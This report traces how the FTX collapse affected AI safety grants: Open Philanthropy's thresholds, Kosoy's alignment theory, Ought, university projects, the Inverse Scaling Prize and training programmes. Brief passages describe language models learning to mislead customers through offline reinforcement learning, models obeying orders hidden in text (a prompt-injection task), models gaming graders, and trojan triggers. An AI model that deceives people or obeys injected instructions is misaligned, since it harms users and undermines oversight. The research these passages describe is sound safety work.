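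In mid-2022, before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy responded to the market decline by giving $350 million to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) adds that the threshold for global health and wellbeing grants roughly doubled, mainly because of the fall in assets. Since the Future Fund was not a major donor to global health, these changes are about the best available evidence of what would have happened without the collapse of FTX. The comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy thinks its grants on catastrophic risks vary much more in value than its global health grants, so the same loss of assets should have affected the two areas differently.

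The loss of FTX was large too. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reports that the Future Fund was expected to supply up to 40% of effective altruism's longtermist grants that year. FTX's founders held a similar share of the combined wealth behind the two funders. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* cites 80,000 Hours' figures of $22.5 billion for Open Philanthropy and $16.5 billion for FTX's founders. It objects that such totals leave out donors like the Gates Foundation, which is a good point about global health but much less relevant to AI safety.

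The money Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give in later years mattered even more. According to Berger, it had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. When that prospect disappeared, its estimate of all future money for reducing catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefits of funding grow with the logarithm of the amount spent. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so halving the total doubles that value. On that assumption, the loss of FTX alone justified more than doubling the threshold.

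This would make it at least as important as the fall in assets, but the calculation depends on a forecast that was badly wrong. Part of the rise in the threshold reversed an earlier reduction. Open Philanthropy had lowered its threshold when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful, and during that time it helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. After the collapse, the purchase no longer met the standard, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell it.

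The set of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had also been growing, by about 50% a year according to Berger's estimate, though perhaps more slowly of late. At that rate it would more than triple in three years, and a fixed budget would cover a shrinking share of it.

By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had recovered about half of its losses but decided to keep the higher threshold for catastrophic risks, so the fall in assets cannot fully explain the threshold. Berger also wanted to avoid what he called the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants in the FTX era, which suggests that Open Philanthropy would have become somewhat stricter even with more money.

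### Should a funder spend more after a shock?

One reader of the November announcement urged Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending substantially for about a year instead of becoming more selective. The reader argued that stranded projects needed time to find other donors, and that people might hesitate to start new projects if existing ones were left to fail.

A second reader replied that many projects might never find another donor, especially in a recession, and that FTX's support did not prove they were worth saving. If the weakest fifth were not, it would be better to give their staff three months' funding to find other work. A third suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they believed in most, and starting with those. The researchers and their ideas were as good as before, so an extra dollar should now achieve more than usual.

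The third reader also argued on theoretical grounds that a funder who expects its threshold to fall next year is rejecting projects today that are better than some it will soon accept. Investment returns aside, it should spend more now and less later until it no longer expects the threshold to fall. An unexpected loss still raises the threshold, because it leaves less money for every year.

The disagreement was largely about how funding and the supply of good projects would change, which neither side could know in November 2022. Someone who expected new billionaires to join effective altruism, as one commenter suggested, had reason to keep spending at the 2022 rate. Karnofsky expected good projects to outgrow the available money for several years, which was a reason to save.

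In January some readers objected that even a 20-year plan was too long if very capable AI might arrive sooner, and one proposed spending the money for AI risk within five to ten years. Spending it that quickly would have changed the budget far more than the choice between 20 and 50 years. At a 5% return, a foundation can spend about 13% of its initial capital each year for ten years, or 23% for five. Open Philanthropy replied that money might be more useful shortly before such systems arrived, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a modest chance of a longer wait was a reason to save some of it. It had also looked at the projects just below the threshold and did not think they were strong enough.

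Open Philanthropy would have struggled to spend much more in any case. Its grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff responsible for them only doubled, and Berger later thought it had hired too slowly. Spending in this area barely rose in 2023, but Open Philanthropy (2025) reported $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research in 2024 and expected more than $130 million for 2025. That later growth supports the case for bridging grants in 2023, at least for projects only slightly below the threshold.

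### The unpublished tiers

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could identify those projects, because it did not publish the tiers. A reader who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship asked it to publish them, pointing out that GiveWell was much more open about which charities met its standard. Publishing the tiers would give people who wanted to start an organisation a better idea of their chances, and would let other funders look for good projects that Open Philanthropy had passed over.

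Other readers thought the list would do harm. They expected people to treat a low tier as a verdict on an organisation when it applied to a single grant, and to judge it without the private information behind the decision. They also expected organisations to dispute their positions, and thought someone at Open Philanthropy might have to contact 100 or more grantees for permission. The staff had put the ranking together so quickly that one reader suggested treating each grant's position as uncertain by a tier in either direction.

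People from several organisations, including Lightcone, offered to have their organisations' tiers made public. One of them, from the Atlas Fellowship, later withdrew the offer because readers would probably misinterpret the results. A more modest proposal was to tell each grantee its tier privately, which would have avoided most of the objections and warned organisations early to look for other donors. One reader believed that Open Philanthropy was not doing this either.

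## Mathematical alignment theory at Cornell and ALTER

Mathematical research on alignment was especially vulnerable to the higher funding thresholds of 2023 because its benefits are distant and hard to score. This does not show that theory lost more than any other kind of work when the Future Fund closed. The fund had committed about $2.0 million to theory in three grants. The largest was $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell University, and the other two went to the Israeli organisation ALTER.

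In alignment theory, researchers usually study a simplified mathematical model of an AI system and try to prove how it will behave under stated assumptions. The Cornell grant was for Levine, students and collaborators to do such work in the mathematics department. The fund's one-sentence description doesn't name a particular problem, so the grant seems intended for a research group more than a fixed project. The fund's published accounts don't show how much of the $1.5 million Cornell received, whether anyone replaced the rest, or what research came of it. This is a serious gap because the grant made up about three quarters of the money for theory.

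ALTER's two grants are much better documented. One gave ALTER $320,000, partly for conferences and small grants to find academics who could work on AI safety. The other, a regrant of $200,000, was to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on ALTER's board, for 18 months to three years. Kosoy advertised the job in April 2022 in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. Candidates could live almost anywhere but had to have proved original theorems.

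### Learning with an incomplete model

Kosoy's programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to make plans. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy compares the goal to cryptography. A proof that a code is secure shows engineers which assumptions they need to check, even though it can't stop someone from using their birthday as a password. Kosoy wants similar proofs that an AI design is aligned. She argues that experiments alone aren't enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will hold for larger or different systems.

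Much of learning theory assumes that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. An agent in the real world can rarely count on this, because the world is far more complicated than anything the agent can compute. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.

Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. Physics and common habits partly determine what other cars will do, but individual drivers have quirks that the car can't predict. So for each action *x*, a hypothesis *h* gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, *h*(*x*), rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis would give. The theory assumes that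 an adversary chooses a distribution from this set and may choose differently every time.

The value of an action is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for it. If *V* is the value of the best action, the agent's regret after *T* rounds is

*R*(*T*) = *T* × *V* − (the expected total reward the agent actually earns).

Suppose the car has two routes. Whatever the other drivers do, the first gives an average reward of at least 0.6 per trip and the second at least 0.4, so *V* is 0.6. If regret is provably at most 10√*T*, the car's average reward falls short of 0.6 by at most 0.1 over 10,000 trips, and by at most 0.01 over a million. By then it has learned to do nearly as well as a car that knew the true hypothesis from the start but could not foresee what the other drivers would do.

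More than one hypothesis can be true at once, so this standard is less lenient than it may seem. If the second route in fact always yields at least 0.9, and the car is also considering that hypothesis, the guarantee holds for 0.9 as well.

### Why few funders supported this work

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced this approach, which they call infra-Bayesianism, in August 2020. By 2023, Kosoy thought progress had been good for the hours spent, but wrote that most of the work lay ahead and that a solution might not come in time. A funder who wanted results within a year or two had little reason to support the approach.

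The programme was also hard to judge. Most of its written output was technical and left readers confused about its purpose, so Kosoy kept having to explain it in private conversations. Checking the mathematics requires much the same training as the people Kosoy was trying to hire would need, and few grantmakers are likely to have it.

AI companies had little reason to pay either, since a theorem about an idealised agent doesn't help them fix a model they are about to release. Kosoy's own support came from within the field. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the LTFF.

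### What ALTER received and returned

ALTER had already received about a million shekels from FTX's foundation when the exchange failed, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*. The money was worth some $288,000 in December 2022, about as much as ALTER's annual budget. ALTER's founder, David Manheim, assumed that ALTER would have to return it, treated it as lost and stopped several projects. The article says the donation was for a campaign to iodise Israel's table salt. ALTER did run such a campaign, but the Future Fund's description of the $320,000 grant mentions only AI safety and biological risk. The two sums are probably the same grant, because $320,000 was worth roughly a million shekels in early 2022.

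In early 2023 ALTER reported that, because of its grant from the FTX Future Fund, its bank no longer let it accept money from international organisations, so it couldn't collect grants that other funders had already awarded. It had largely solved the problem by the middle of the year (ALTER, 2023).

By the end of 2023, ALTER had reached a settlement with the FTX estate and could return everything it had not spent. It had spent or committed about a third of the grant before the bankruptcy. If that was a third of $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and gave back about $213,000.

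It is unclear how much of the $200,000 for Kosoy's programme the fund ever paid. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists the $320,000 in ALTER's income but not the $200,000. ALTER had hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein and, after the collapse, had to look for other money to replace his grant.

By mid-2023 ALTER had a promise of replacement money from a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a randomly chosen winner decides where the whole pool goes. But it reported that its first hire had been "not as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to give future recruits more guidance and to hire them only once she understood what they intended to do. Losing the grant can't have helped, but ALTER attributed the problem to management, and the appointment might have failed even with FTX's money.

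### The new funders

Two sources of support replaced the lost regrant within about a year. A separate project in the United States used the lottery money to hire another researcher, Gergely Szucs, by the end of 2023. Lightspeed Grants, which distributed mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, awarded ALTER $316,900 for learning theory and other mathematical work on alignment. That grant alone was more than one and a half times the size of the regrant.

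In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, began funding Kosoy's work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Unlike the earlier donors, ARIA was neither a charity nor part of the effective altruism movement. The funding came at a good time, because MIRI was moving away from mathematical safety research and ALTER (2024) was looking for other money to support Kosoy's work.

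Funding remained uneven. At the end of 2024, ALTER reported that SFF had given it a small fast grant but nothing in its main round, which had too many applicants. One of SFF's evaluators thought organisations with several priorities were harder to assess.

A few months later, Kosoy tried to set up a three-month mentorship programme for two to four mathematicians or computer scientists. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, she first reported only modest interest and later announced that she had cancelled it for lack of money. There was also a shortage of people, although more than 100 had told ALTER in 2023 that they were interested in mathematical alignment.

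By mid-2025 Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), with what ALTER (2025) called "new and additional support". In an undated appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for funding to cover a third researcher for a year but raised nothing. The appeal probably dates from after Szucs left in 2025, because it lists only Kosoy and Appel as the team. According to the appeal, the group had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, funded by ARIA, the donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and SFF.

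The Future Fund's regrant would have provided between $67,000 and $133,000 a year, depending on how long it lasted. The $400,000 covers the whole group rather than just one new post, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the programme was clearly larger than the part FTX had promised to fund. ALTER (2026) reports that CORAL has funding until about the end of 2027 from ARIA, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Open Philanthropy.

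### What the programme produced

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), based on her master's thesis, proved that an agent can keep its regret to about √*T* in a large class of problems where each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints. Appel and Kosoy then extended the theory to many more kinds of decision and worked out which problems are learnable. They also improved the earlier bound, so that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis rather than the square of that number.

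Part of Appel and Kosoy's method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the agent's forecasts stray outside what the hypothesis allows. The method sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis were true and the forecasts kept violating it, its bettor would eventually have more than that total, which is impossible. The forecasts must therefore come to fit every true hypothesis. But Appel and Kosoy did not show that a computer could run their method in a reasonable time.

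Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler case without probabilities. If a file of Python code begins with "2=", the next character must be another equals sign, but after that several characters are possible. The learner names a set of characters and makes a mistake if the set omits the real one or includes one that the true rules forbid. Kosoy proved that, for any collection of possible rules, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over *N* predictions stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. The paper was on the 2026 *Conference Program* of COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, where Appel and Kosoy's paper had appeared the year before.

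Kosoy and Pathak (2026) have since solved the problem of computing time in one special case, where the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and the constraints are linear. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gives an algorithm for this case that runs in a reasonable time and keeps regret to about √*T*. The algorithm repeats an action that looks promising until the average outcome no longer fits its current picture of the world, then widens the picture and chooses again. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm exists.

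The researchers first proved a weaker bound of about *T*^(2/3), which over a million rounds means a regret of around 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement after they gave it their notes. If AI can speed up theory like this, slow progress will become a weaker reason for funders to avoid theoretical work.

Another paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), has begun to test agents of this kind. None of this work comes close to proving that a real AI system is aligned, and Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step. The Future Fund can take little credit for this work. Appel and Kosoy's paper, Kosoy and Pathak's paper, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* all acknowledge their funders, and none of them names the Future Fund.

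### Did theory lose the most?

Theory accounted for about 15% of the money in the AI grants that can be sorted by kind of work. Experimental research accounted for more, even excluding Ought's grant.

It is also doubtful that theory lost a larger share of its own funding than other kinds of research did. The two cryptocurrency gifts MIRI received in 2021 alone totalled ten times what the Future Fund promised to theory, though not all of MIRI's spending went to mathematics. The claim is more convincing for individual groups. In a programme as small as Kosoy's, one grant could pay for half the researchers, so losing it was serious even though other donors later replaced the money. Levine's group had far more at stake, and if no one replaced its grant, theory may well have recovered less of its lost money than other kinds of research.

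The other explanation for theory's difficulties is that funders and researchers were already turning towards experiments on large models. The release of ChatGPT, in the same month as the collapse, must have strengthened this trend. MIRI's change of direction, which took away one of Kosoy's main supporters, fits this explanation well, because MIRI had large reserves and changed direction more than a year after FTX failed. The collapse also does not explain the failed appeals of 2025 well, since they came after new donors had replaced the FTX money.

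Some funders still supported theory. ARIA and Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, both funded Kosoy and Pathak's work, and AISI includes learning theory among the research areas of its funding programme, the Alignment Project. But support may depend on the kind of theory. AISI's *Learning Theory* is mainly about how training shapes what a model does in new situations, which is closer to experimental work than a general theory of idealised agents is.

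## Experiments on language models and human values

The Future Fund promised most of its money for experiments on language models and human values to Ought, and a total of about $2.1 million to four university projects. The two remaining grants were to give Peter Hrosso $230,000 to train language models to estimate probabilities as a prediction market does, and Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia, $100,000 for research assistants over three years.

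### Ought and Elicit

Ought was a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its research assistant, Elicit, used language models to find scientific papers and extract information from them. Ought also used the project to test an idea about alignment that it called supervising the process.

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding good final answers. This works poorly when nobody can tell which answers are good. When asked whether a new drug is safe over 20 years, for example, the system may learn to give answers that merely convince the person marking them. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps instead. A system would look for trials of the drug, extract the size and result of each, discard the badly run ones and combine the rest. A reader could check any step against the original papers. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), a short notice of a later grant, describes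 the aim as avoiding the risks of opaque systems and badly specified goals.

Checking twenty steps takes longer than checking one answer, and a system limited to steps that people can follow may perform worse than one without that limit. With Elicit, Ought could find out whether researchers would use such a system despite these drawbacks.

By July 2022 Ought had received a little over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from SFF and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation. The Future Fund's $5 million was more than these grants combined.

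Most of the money seems to have arrived. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, which draws on the charity's US tax filings, lists contributions of $5,002,325 for the year from March 2022 to February 2023, compared with $766,287 the year before. The public filing omits donors' names, so the match with the Future Fund's $5 million could be a coincidence. If the fund paid in full, all other donors together gave Ought only $2,325 that year.

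The balance sheet makes it unlikely that much of this income was still unpaid. Ought used accrual accounting, so it could record a firm promise as income before the money arrived, but it would list any unpaid part as money owed to it. Intellispect's *Ought Inc*, another copy of the filing, puts the grants and pledges still owed to Ought in February 2023 at zero. Ought then held about $5.9 million in cash and savings, according to Siviq's *Ought Inc*.

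Ought had spent $3.1 million over the year, twice as much as the year before, with more than a third going on information technology. Its savings would have lasted nearly two years at that rate, which put it in a very different position from grantees still waiting for their first payment. Its main risk was that FTX's creditors would want the money back. Its balance sheet listed no debt to them, and its only liabilities were $217,117 in bills and accrued expenses.

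In September 2023, Ought announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated social purpose as well as shareholders (Ought, 2023). Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and took a stake in it, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members with no financial interest in Elicit, made the decision. They argued that a company could raise more money and grow faster, and that the stake made the sale financially sensible for Ought. They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years.

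Elicit raised $9 million from investors, nearly twice the Future Fund's grant. The venture firm Fifty Years led the round, and the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month. It planned to spend the money on the product and hiring.

There is little evidence that investors rescued Ought from the collapse of FTX. Neither announcement mentions FTX, and Ought still had plenty of money the winter before. Elicit was also beginning to look like a business, as Ought's income from its services rose from $4,000 to $795,267 in the year to February 2024. The collapse may still have mattered indirectly, by removing the donor most likely to fund Elicit's next stage of growth. With the Future Fund gone and Open Philanthropy more selective, a team spending $3 million a year had good reason to look for investors.

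Ought also still had donors. It received $1.36 million in contributions in the year of the split, and the Future of Life Institute published its recommendation of $358,000 for general support in July 2023, two months before the announcement.

Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year to February 2024, although its spending exceeded its income by only $250,000. The other $3.5 million may be related to the transfer to Elicit, but the published totals don't show the cause or rule out a payment to FTX's estate. The following year Ought spent just $43,510, about what a nearly dormant charity would spend, yet it recorded $8.2 million in income, which is also unexplained.

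Investors were a good source of money for the part of Ought's work that could become a product. Researchers will pay for answers they can check, so Elicit had a commercial reason to keep showing its sources. A study finding that people overlook errors even when they can see every step would be just as valuable for alignment, but would do little to increase Elicit's sales. The $9 million is therefore a poor measure of how much research on supervision survived.

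### Four university projects

Two of the university grants were about how an AI system can learn what people want. Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley, was awarded $800,000 to develop systems that find the causes of human preferences by interacting with people.

To see the difficulty, imagine a household robot that watches its owner put away plates. The owner always chooses the left-hand shelf, which is also the dry one. Suppose the robot scores each shelf as

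score = *a* × (dry) + *b* × (left),

where each word in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every shelf it has seen is either both dry and left or neither, so its observations tell it only about the sum *a* + *b*. A robot with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 behaves exactly like one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, until they move to a kitchen where the dry shelf is on the right. Watching the owner for another year in the old kitchen won't help. The robot has to ask, or try a dry shelf on the right and see how the owner reacts, which is why the interaction matters.

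Daniel Brown at the University of Utah was awarded $280,000 to work on checking whether a system has learned the right values. He planned to develop practical tests and try them out with users. The tests were meant to let a person examine a system with a few well-chosen questions rather than watch it for months. In the example, a person could tell the two robots apart with one question, by asking each whether it would rather use a dry shelf on the right or a damp one on the left. Real systems have far more than two features to get wrong, and a short test can catch only the errors its questions cover.

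The other two projects were about language models that mislead people. Sergey Levine, also at Berkeley, received $600,000 to study the risk of deception and persuasion when developers combine language models with offline reinforcement learning. In this method, a system learns from records of past behaviour which actions led to the best results. A language model that only imitates sales conversations will sound like an average salesperson. One that also learns which conversations ended in a sale can pick out the most effective tactics, and if customers bought more when the salesperson misled them, it may learn to mislead them too, without being told to.

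Gabriel Recchia at the University of Cambridge was awarded $380,000 to train versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to find flaws in the arguments other models gave for their own answers. Recchia then wanted to test whether the criticisms helped people without expert knowledge decide which arguments to believe. This test is essential because a model that finds fault with everything would also lead people to reject correct answers. Ought was similarly interested in how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

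The outcome of the four grants is much less clear than in Ought's case. As with the Cornell grant, the fund's published accounts don't show how much of the $2.1 million the universities received or who covered any shortfall. Later papers on the same subjects are also weak evidence, because laboratories usually have several grants at once and a paper on deception or reward learning might have been funded by others. Recchia produced one related result in 2022, but as an entrant in a competition that the Future Fund also financed.

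### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for finding important tasks on which larger models do worse. The Future Fund had committed $250,000 for the prizes, and a group including Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman ran the contest for FAR, an AI safety research organisation.

The contest was relevant to safety because developers train language models to predict text, which isn't quite what users want from them. If models get worse at some tasks as they get better at prediction, the training may be encouraging unwanted behaviour, and larger models would aggravate the problem.

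The Inverse Scaling Prize ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022 and drew more than 80 different entries over two rounds. The organisers gave eleven third prizes, four in the first round and seven in the second. They awarded no grand prize because they found no robust problem of major long-term importance in the entries. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* describes the seven new tasks and improved versions of two first-round tasks.

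| Task | What the model had to do | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction, such as that someone whose only possible pet is a dog, and who has no dog, has no pet | Reject it |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with an unusual word | Give the familiar ending |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a sentence that contains an order | Obey the order |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help to answer a question | Choose one that added nothing new |
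| Pattern Matching Suppression | Break an alternating pattern at the end | Continue the pattern |
| Sig Figs (Recchia's entry) | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that number of decimal places |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after seeing solved examples | Copy the answer to the last example |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence with its mistakes | Correct the mistakes |
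| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after being told that π is 462 | Answer 3 |

The organisers noticed a few common causes. In several tasks, what a model had learned in training conflicted with the prompt, and larger models relied more on their training. Other tasks included worked examples that were correct but misleading. In one first-round winner, hindsight neglect, models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking. In the examples, the good bets had all won and the bad ones had all lost, so a model could learn to judge bets by their results instead of their odds. Small models missed this pattern and guessed, while larger ones picked it up and got the actual question wrong.

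A third cause was an easy task hidden inside a harder one. To answer the question about π correctly, a model has to notice the new definition, but it can instead ignore it and answer the ordinary question. For example, a tiny model that understands neither version might be right half the time by chance. A bigger one that knows the value of π might be right only 20% of the time, and an even bigger one that also follows the redefinition might reach 90%. Someone who had tested only the first two would think that performance simply fell with size, because they wouldn't have seen it rise again to form a U-shaped curve.

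Readers of the results found weaknesses in individual tasks. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question appeared to be "yes", so a growing tendency to say "no" could look like a failure of logic. In Prompt Injection, one reader found that an OpenAI model copied the sentence correctly if it began with a lowercase letter, as the example sentences did. Replacing "sentences" with "inputs" in the instructions also fixed the error. Recchia's task used many different wordings, so it was less open to this objection.

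Newer models then reversed some of the trends. A reader's comment on the *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* pointed to U-shaped results from PaLM, a large Google model, and quoted OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. The commenter thought the contest was mainly useful as a warning against extrapolating from the models available at the time. That is fair as far as the trends go, but a fault in a model people are using, such as obeying an order hidden in a document, is worth finding even if larger models eventually lose it.

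Entries closed two weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the work was largely done, but the organisers had not yet announced the second-round prizes. Open Philanthropy gave FAR $49,500 for the contest. The grant description doesn't mention FTX or who ultimately received the money, but the most likely explanation is that it replaced the missing prize money. Divided equally among the eleven prizes, the grant would come to $4,500 each.

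A fifth of the original $250,000 may have been enough to cover the prizes, because the organisers awarded only third prizes. Much of the money would probably have gone unspent even if FTX had survived, so counting all of it as lost research funding would exaggerate the damage.

The fund had also backed three smaller competitions at academic conferences. Two were at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One offered $50,000 for detecting trojans, hidden triggers that make a model suddenly change its behaviour. The other had $155,000 for training systems with human feedback in the game Minecraft. The third competition, at the computer vision conference ECCV, had $30,000 for papers on making models robust against inputs designed to fool them.

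### Academics without their money

Journalists soon found researchers who were waiting for payments. Four days after the Future Fund's staff resigned, Service (2022) reported in the *Science* article *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* that it was unclear how much of the fund's $132 million had been paid. Josh Morrison, whose organisation 1Day Sooner works on preparing for pandemics, told Service it was "definitely a mess".

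The most detailed account is a Reuters article from April 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). It describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 for tuition of about £27,000 a year and living costs of £18,000. He had received nothing by November, but expected the money in time for his first bill at the end of term. When he read about FTX's collapse, he didn't realise at first that it affected him.

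His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. The article doesn't mention whether he applied to Open Philanthropy's call for affected grantees, whose six-week target for decisions left little time before a deadline like his.

Howcroft used the fund's announcements to count at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and a total of more than $13 million for university projects. These figures cover all the fund's causes and include money that the universities may have received. One grantee, an American student, believed that hundreds of other students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. The student based this estimate on the numbers in online groups, and it is little more than a guess. Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge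 did not answer Reuters' questions, which is partly why so little is known about the larger grants.

Kettnaker's case shows the limits of the protection a university offers. A professor with a permanent post keeps a salary when a grant fails, and can use an established reputation and laboratory to apply elsewhere. But the grant often pays for students, assistants and computing time, so the people hired to do the research may have to leave even if the university keeps it going. This risk applied to Shi's three years of research assistants and, in principle, to the students whom Lionel Levine's Cornell grant was to support.

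Much also depended on when the money arrived. Ought had no university to support it, but it had probably received its $5 million before FTX failed. Kettnaker was at one of the richest universities in Europe and had to leave within three months because his first payment was late.

Universities could also return money they had already received. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reports that the University of Toronto was preparing to give back a grant for a platform that collects academics' forecasts of research results in the social sciences. Two other Canadian universities with FTX grants would not tell The Logic what they planned to do.

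## Independent researchers and training programmes

When Korbinian Kettnaker lost his Future Fund grant, his Cambridge college could keep his place open, but other people the fund supported worked on their own. The fund's published list includes six AI grants to individuals, all from regrantors and worth between $28,000 and $50,000 each. Thomas Kwa's $37,500 was for three months of AI safety research, and David Xu's $50,000 was for six. Andi Peng's $42,600 was for four months of salary and computing costs. Aaron Scher's $28,500 was for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley, and Kris Shrishak's $28,000 was for research on how cryptography might help AI safety. The last grant was $46,000 to Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate, for a salary, computing time and a scholarship to work on the safety of language models.

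All six were on the list by the end of July 2022, so most of this work was probably finished or nearly finished when FTX failed. The researchers mainly lost the chance of a second grant. They had no employer to pay them between grants, only their savings, and few people can save enough from three months' pay to work unpaid for another three.

Independent researchers also have costs that an employer usually covers. Oliver Habryka, then an LTFF manager, thought they should earn 20% to 40% more than employees to pay for things like health insurance and payroll taxes. He set the size of a grant by taking what the person could earn in industry and subtracting 30%. After the collapse, he was undecided about whether the LTFF should pay much less, and accept losing some talented people, so that it could cope better with the next shock.

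Some individuals also worried about whether to give money back. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes a grantee who offered unspent money to FTX's estate and got no answer. The grantee planned to give it to the charity Feeding America instead, but did not feel obliged to replace money already spent on taxes or moving house.

### Four training programmes

The fund's largest training grant, up to $490,000, went to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students. Teaching had ended before FTX collapsed, so the students did not lose their places. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the course, later offered shorter courses online. The Center was in little danger of closing because Open Philanthropy gave it a large grant in November 2022.

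The Future Fund had promised Apart Research $95,000 to set up an organisation that would share research ideas and bring new people into the field. Apart survived and became known for weekend research competitions, though it is unclear whose money replaced FTX's. It is also unclear whose money replaced the $200,000 for AI Safety Support, which offered coaching, events and research training.

One of the founders of AI Safety Support had also started the fourth programme, AI Safety Camp, whose troubles are far better documented. The camp puts newcomers into small teams that spend about three months on a research project, usually online and alongside a job or a degree. It ran eight times in its first five years, for 251 participants. The Future Fund's $290,000 was to cover part of the camp's two directors' salaries and the costs of meeting in person.

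After the collapse, AI Safety Camp set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff. At the camp's usual rate of $7,000 a month each, that comes to $252,000, so this is almost certainly the same money. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers ran the next edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

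The camp had asked Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to replace the FTX money, and Open Philanthropy declined. The organisers knew of at least one other training organisation that got the same answer. They thought the camp did not fit any of Open Philanthropy's programmes, which supported early-career people, university courses, and schemes that selected highly talented young people. One organiser, Remmelt Ellen, had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and suspected that the tone of his criticism had hurt the camp's chances. This account comes only from the camp, but it suggests that grant size was not the only obstacle, since $255,000 is almost exactly Open Philanthropy's median grant for AI safety.

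By January 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp had used up their savings. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, they asked for $28,000 to run a minimal edition the following year. Five donors had offered $7,000 between them, and Lucius Bushnaq had given €5,000. Bushnaq had taken part in the camp two years earlier, in a team studying why neural networks develop separate modules. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists a $125,000 grant from the LTFF for the team's later work, and Bushnaq continued the research at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Six people at Apollo, including two co-founders, had attended the camp.

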